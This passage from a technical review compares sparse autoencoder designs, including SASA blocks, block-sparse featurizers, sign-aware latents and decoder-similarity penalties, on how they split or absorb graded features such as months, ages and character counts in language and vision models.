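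| Measure | SASA | BatchTopK | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 25.3% | 21.7% (TopK) |
| Mean family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 55.2% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |
| Automatic interpretation score | 83.2% | 87.7% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |

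The first-letter absorption test, from Chanin and colleagues, doesn't involve a graded variable, because a word either starts with S or doesn't. SASA's advantage on this test also depends on the settings. With 60 active decoder vectors instead of 120, BatchTopK did better, at 9.1 per cent against SASA's 10.7. In dictionaries half the size, TopK did better than SASA at both settings.

Family absorption applies a similar test to ten groups of words: weekdays, months, seasons, numbers, colours, directions, countries, US cities, languages and animals. Only the numbers are plain amounts, although several other groups have a circular order. Dalili and Mahdavi report only the average over all ten groups, so the result for numbers could be quite different. The scoring also favours SASA, because it compares a unit of six decoder vectors with single latents.

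When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the block width from six to two but kept the total number of active decoder vectors the same, mean family absorption worsened from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. This is fairly good evidence that the block itself reduces absorption, although the scoring also favours wider blocks.

Member prediction is a fairer comparison. The researchers chose the block that best detected a family, such as weekday names, and trained a linear classifier on its six coordinates to predict which member the text mentioned. For ordinary SAEs, the classifier could use up to six latents. When every model could use 24 decoder vectors, SASA reached 94.8 per cent and BatchTopK 86.7 per cent. The ordinary SAE therefore had much of the information but spread it over more latents. However, the classifier treats members as unrelated categories, so mistaking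 3 for 4 counts the same as mistaking 3 for 9, and a high score doesn't show that a block keeps numbers in order.

SASA's reconstructions are worse than the others. The reconstruction score compares GPT-2's predictions before and after the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and 100 per cent means no loss. SASA falls short of that by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the others. Automatic descriptions also fit SASA's blocks less well. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not suit a block that combines several related values.

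A block can combine features that should be counted separately. One of the GPT-2 blocks responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions of its six dimensions. Because of tiling, counting latents overestimates the number of features, but counting blocks like this one would underestimate it.

### Circles, helices, months and ages

The most direct tests of SASA on variables with one degree of freedom used synthetic data. Dalili and Mahdavi placed a circle and a helix in a 64-dimensional space, added 5 per cent noise and gave each dictionary 256 decoder vectors. Each latent in the ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs responded to only part of a curve, whereas a single SASA block responded to the whole curve. The block had four decoder vectors, and the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs could also use four per input, so SASA didn't succeed by using more of them. But SASA allows negative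 coordinates and the ordinary SAEs don't, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of grouping decoder vectors into blocks.

In another synthetic experiment, TopK used 2.0 latents on average for a one-dimensional feature and SASA used one block. TopK probably needed two latents because these features took both positive and negative values, and an ordinary latent can represent only one side of zero. But the blocks reconstructed the one-dimensional features less well. At the smaller of two budgets, blocks of eight explained 91.6 per cent of their variance and TopK explained 99.6 per cent. A wide block therefore has a drawback and no obvious benefit for a quantity that lies on a ray.

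Dalili and Mahdavi looked at months and ages in Mistral 7B, where the layer 8 activations for month names form a ring. In the published SAE from Engels and colleagues, twelve latents dominate different parts of this ring. SASA needed two blocks for the whole ring rather than one, but within the stronger block, the averages for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order. The two dictionaries weren't closely matched, because the published SAE had twice as many decoder vectors, was trained on twice as much text and had far more latents active at a time.

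Steering experiments tested whether the month block affects this model's output. In prompts that would normally end with a month, removing the block's directions lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. In prompts about unrelated objects, adding a vector from the block raised that probability from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent. The block therefore affects how likely the model is to name a month, but these results don't show that moving around the ring inside the block changes the output from March to April.

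Age is the clearest example of a continuous quantity in the Mistral experiments because it has a low end and a high end. Dalili and Mahdavi found that ages form a curve in the raw activations and that moving along it made the model favour "senior" over "child". But they don't show the curve inside a SASA block, so we don't know whether SASA keeps age together.

### Splits that remain in blocks

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) develop three similar designs for vision models, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Two keep a fixed number of blocks, as SASA does. The third changes the L1 penalty only by summing block lengths instead of activations.

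This change removes the reward for splitting described earlier. With a full battery at (3, 4), for example, a dedicated latent cut the L1 from 7 to 5. If the presence and degree vectors form a block, the block's length is already 5, so a dedicated latent would not reduce the penalty. The same is true at every other angle.

Fel and colleagues tested all three versions on synthetic mixtures of straight features and curved manifolds. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted whether the feature was present, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. The average was between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a possible 0.99, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. Much of that gap comes from the scoring method, because a single latent can't reconstruct a curve even if the SAE as a whole works well.

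Fel and colleagues also applied block-sparse featurizers to InceptionV1, an image recognition network. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that each respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. Fel and colleagues report that these neurons all read from one continuous manifold. Orientation varies by degree, so this is a case of a block keeping a graded variable together, although the variable had been split among the network's own neurons rather than the latents of an SAE.

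An independent test gave less favourable results. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) used samples that each summed four features from a set of 64 straight segments and 64 curved manifolds. One block of the featurizer recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average. A single SAE latent recovered 36%, and the best method of grouping latents after training raised this to 65%. When the features tended to occur together, the grouping method recovered only 59%, while one block still recovered 77%.

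The average combines shapes that gave different results. Over ten training runs, one block almost always captured each straight segment and each helix, but some other shapes needed two blocks in some runs and one in others. The two blocks carried different dimensions of the manifold rather than different ranges, so reading a value would take both. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, even with exactly one block per feature. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split.

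The splits appeared even without an L1 penalty or correlated features, and with blocks wide enough for every shape, so the sparsity rule can't be the only cause. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks through training and found that both members of a pair came to represent the same feature at about the same time, then became nearly perpendicular. Once each covered variation that the other missed, there was no training pressure to remove either. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand why this happens.

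The remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose directions overlap too much with those of a block already accepted. If the overlap later becomes large enough, the block that has won more of these contests permanently excludes the other. On the data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

Straight features have the opposite problem. Every block in the main experiments had three dimensions, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated straight features in a single block. Blocks of different sizes should solve this, and the researchers calculated that assigning features to the right blocks would lower the loss. Training never reached this arrangement, because features settled early into blocks of the wrong size and couldn't move.

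They also trained blocks on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, and tested them on artificial images that varied in colour, position, orientation, frequency and shape. They found dedicated blocks for each of these properties. This is one of the few tests on a position in a trained model, but they give no numbers for it, and on ordinary photographs most features still took several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) continues this work by using objects in images to guide training, but its examples are object categories, such as baseball gloves, rather than quantities.

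### One latent for both ends of an axis

The smallest possible split divides an axis into a positive and a negative half. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". An ordinary SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder vectors to represent these, like the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma Scope. A sign-aware latent can represent both because its activation can be positive or negative.

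The latent first measures how far the activation vector extends along its decoder vector. The latent is positive if the result is above an upper threshold, negative if it is below a lower threshold, and zero in between. A separate calculation then sets the size of the activation. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first step, an idea taken from the earlier gated SAE, so it doesn't shrink the activation's size as an L1 penalty does.

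If a fraction p of features come in opposite pairs, a sign-aware dictionary needs 1 − p/2 times as many latents as an ordinary one. Wieciech and colleagues tested this at three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, by comparing 16,384 sign-aware latents with 32,768 ordinary gated ones. With about 64 active latents, the half-size dictionary's R² was between 0.008 lower and 0.022 higher than the ordinary one's. It also had far fewer dead latents at every site.

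The share of latents that clearly used both signs ranged from 4 to 77 per cent, depending on the site and dictionary size. Using both signs doesn't show that a sign-aware latent represents the two ends of a scale, because it could combine two unrelated features that point in opposite directions. When Wieciech and colleagues examined the 64 most active latents at each site, between 0 and 12 had recognisable contrasts. One of these contrasted an organisation called Parent Revolution with news outlets owned by Rupert Murdoch, which aren't opposite ends of any obvious quantity.

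Negative activations can't merge duplicate latents that point the same way, and they barely reduce the number of latents needed for most curves. A full circle would need half as many, because each latent could cover two opposite arcs, but a curve without opposite points would need as many as before. In the battery example with separate presence and degree directions, the "nearly empty" latent points at (3, 0) and the "nearly full" latent at (3, 4). Those directions are 53 degrees apart, not opposite, so one latent with positive and negative activations couldn't replace both. Values near the middle of an axis are also hard to interpret, because a pressure inside the dead zone gives the same zero as a text that doesn't mention pressure.

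AbsTopK, a simpler design by Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. It should merge the same opposite pairs. Wieciech and colleagues used it as a baseline and tested their own design on artificial signed axes. But no one seems to have plotted a sign-aware latent in a language model against a count, a position or a degree.

### Penalties on similar decoder vectors

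Other designs keep ordinary latents and discourage redundant decoder vectors. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a second, smaller SAE alongside the first to reconstruct the first SAE's decoder vectors. If the second SAE reconstructs decoder vector dᵢ as d̂ᵢ, the first SAE pays a penalty of

exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

averaged over all its latents and multiplied by a weight. The penalty is 1 for a decoder vector that the second SAE reconstructs perfectly, and falls as the error grows. Training alternates between the two SAEs, so the first keeps moving its decoder vectors away from whatever the second has learned.

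On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the first SAE and 1,800 in the second, the best setting reduced the average correlation between two latents' firing by 7.5 per cent. The mean automatic interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the penalty, the SAE increased the language model's loss by 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent without it. On Gemma 2 9B, the interpretability score rose by 8.6 per cent, but the SAEs in that comparison hadn't finished training.

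This penalty targets latents that mix several meanings, and it often splits them into more latents. A latent for "too" became two, one for "excessively" and one for "also", and a latent for "let" became three. These distinctions are useful, but the results give no evidence that the method joins latents for different amounts of the same quantity.

The three tiling latents from the merging test show why it might not. Their decoder vectors were A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.28, 0.96), and B is exactly 0.625 times A plus 0.625 times C. A second SAE with latents for A and C could reconstruct all three vectors perfectly, so the penalty would be the same for each. Training could lower the penalty by dropping B, leaving A and C to represent the middle charges together. But training could also lower the penalty by turning the decoder vectors out of the plane, which would make the reconstruction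 worse without removing the split. For exact duplicates, the penalty would probably push the copies apart, freeing one for another feature.

OrtSAE, by Korznikov and colleagues (2025), is more direct. According to Levinson, it penalises high cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors. This should act strongly against co-linear latents and very fine tilings. When eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and when there are four, it is zero. Using eight instead of four reduces the L1 only slightly, as the tiled circles of Michaud and colleagues also suggested, so a fairly weak penalty could outweigh the reduction. The tiling would then be coarser, but each remaining latent would still cover only part of the circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried the idea on blocks and found it computationally demanding and too severe early in training,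 when blocks that later learn different features can still be similar.

*C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as versions of the same problem, and adds a penalty for allocating one feature to several latents. It measures how much of a feature's direction has leaked into a second latent. This suits duplicates and absorbed features, but it relies on a model in which one ideal direction captures the whole feature, and no such direction exists for a feature that lies along a curve. None of these three penalties seems to have a published test on a count, a position or a degree.

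### A test on the character count

Nobody seems to have trained a block dictionary on the character count, although open models make this fairly easy. A researcher could take layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, where two groups have found the curve, and train a TopK SAE and a block dictionary on the same wrapped text with the same number of active decoder vectors. Blocks of three or four should be wide enough, since three components explain about 97 per cent of the variance of the averages.

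If the ordinary objective causes the tiling, one block should stay active across the whole line, and its coordinates should follow the curve in order. Repeating the experiment with block sizes of one and two, allowing negative coordinates in both, would separate the effect of grouping coordinates from the effect of allowing negative values. If several blocks still divided the count into ranges, the cause would have to be how the dictionary trains or the network itself, which might, for example, have separate features for short and long lines.
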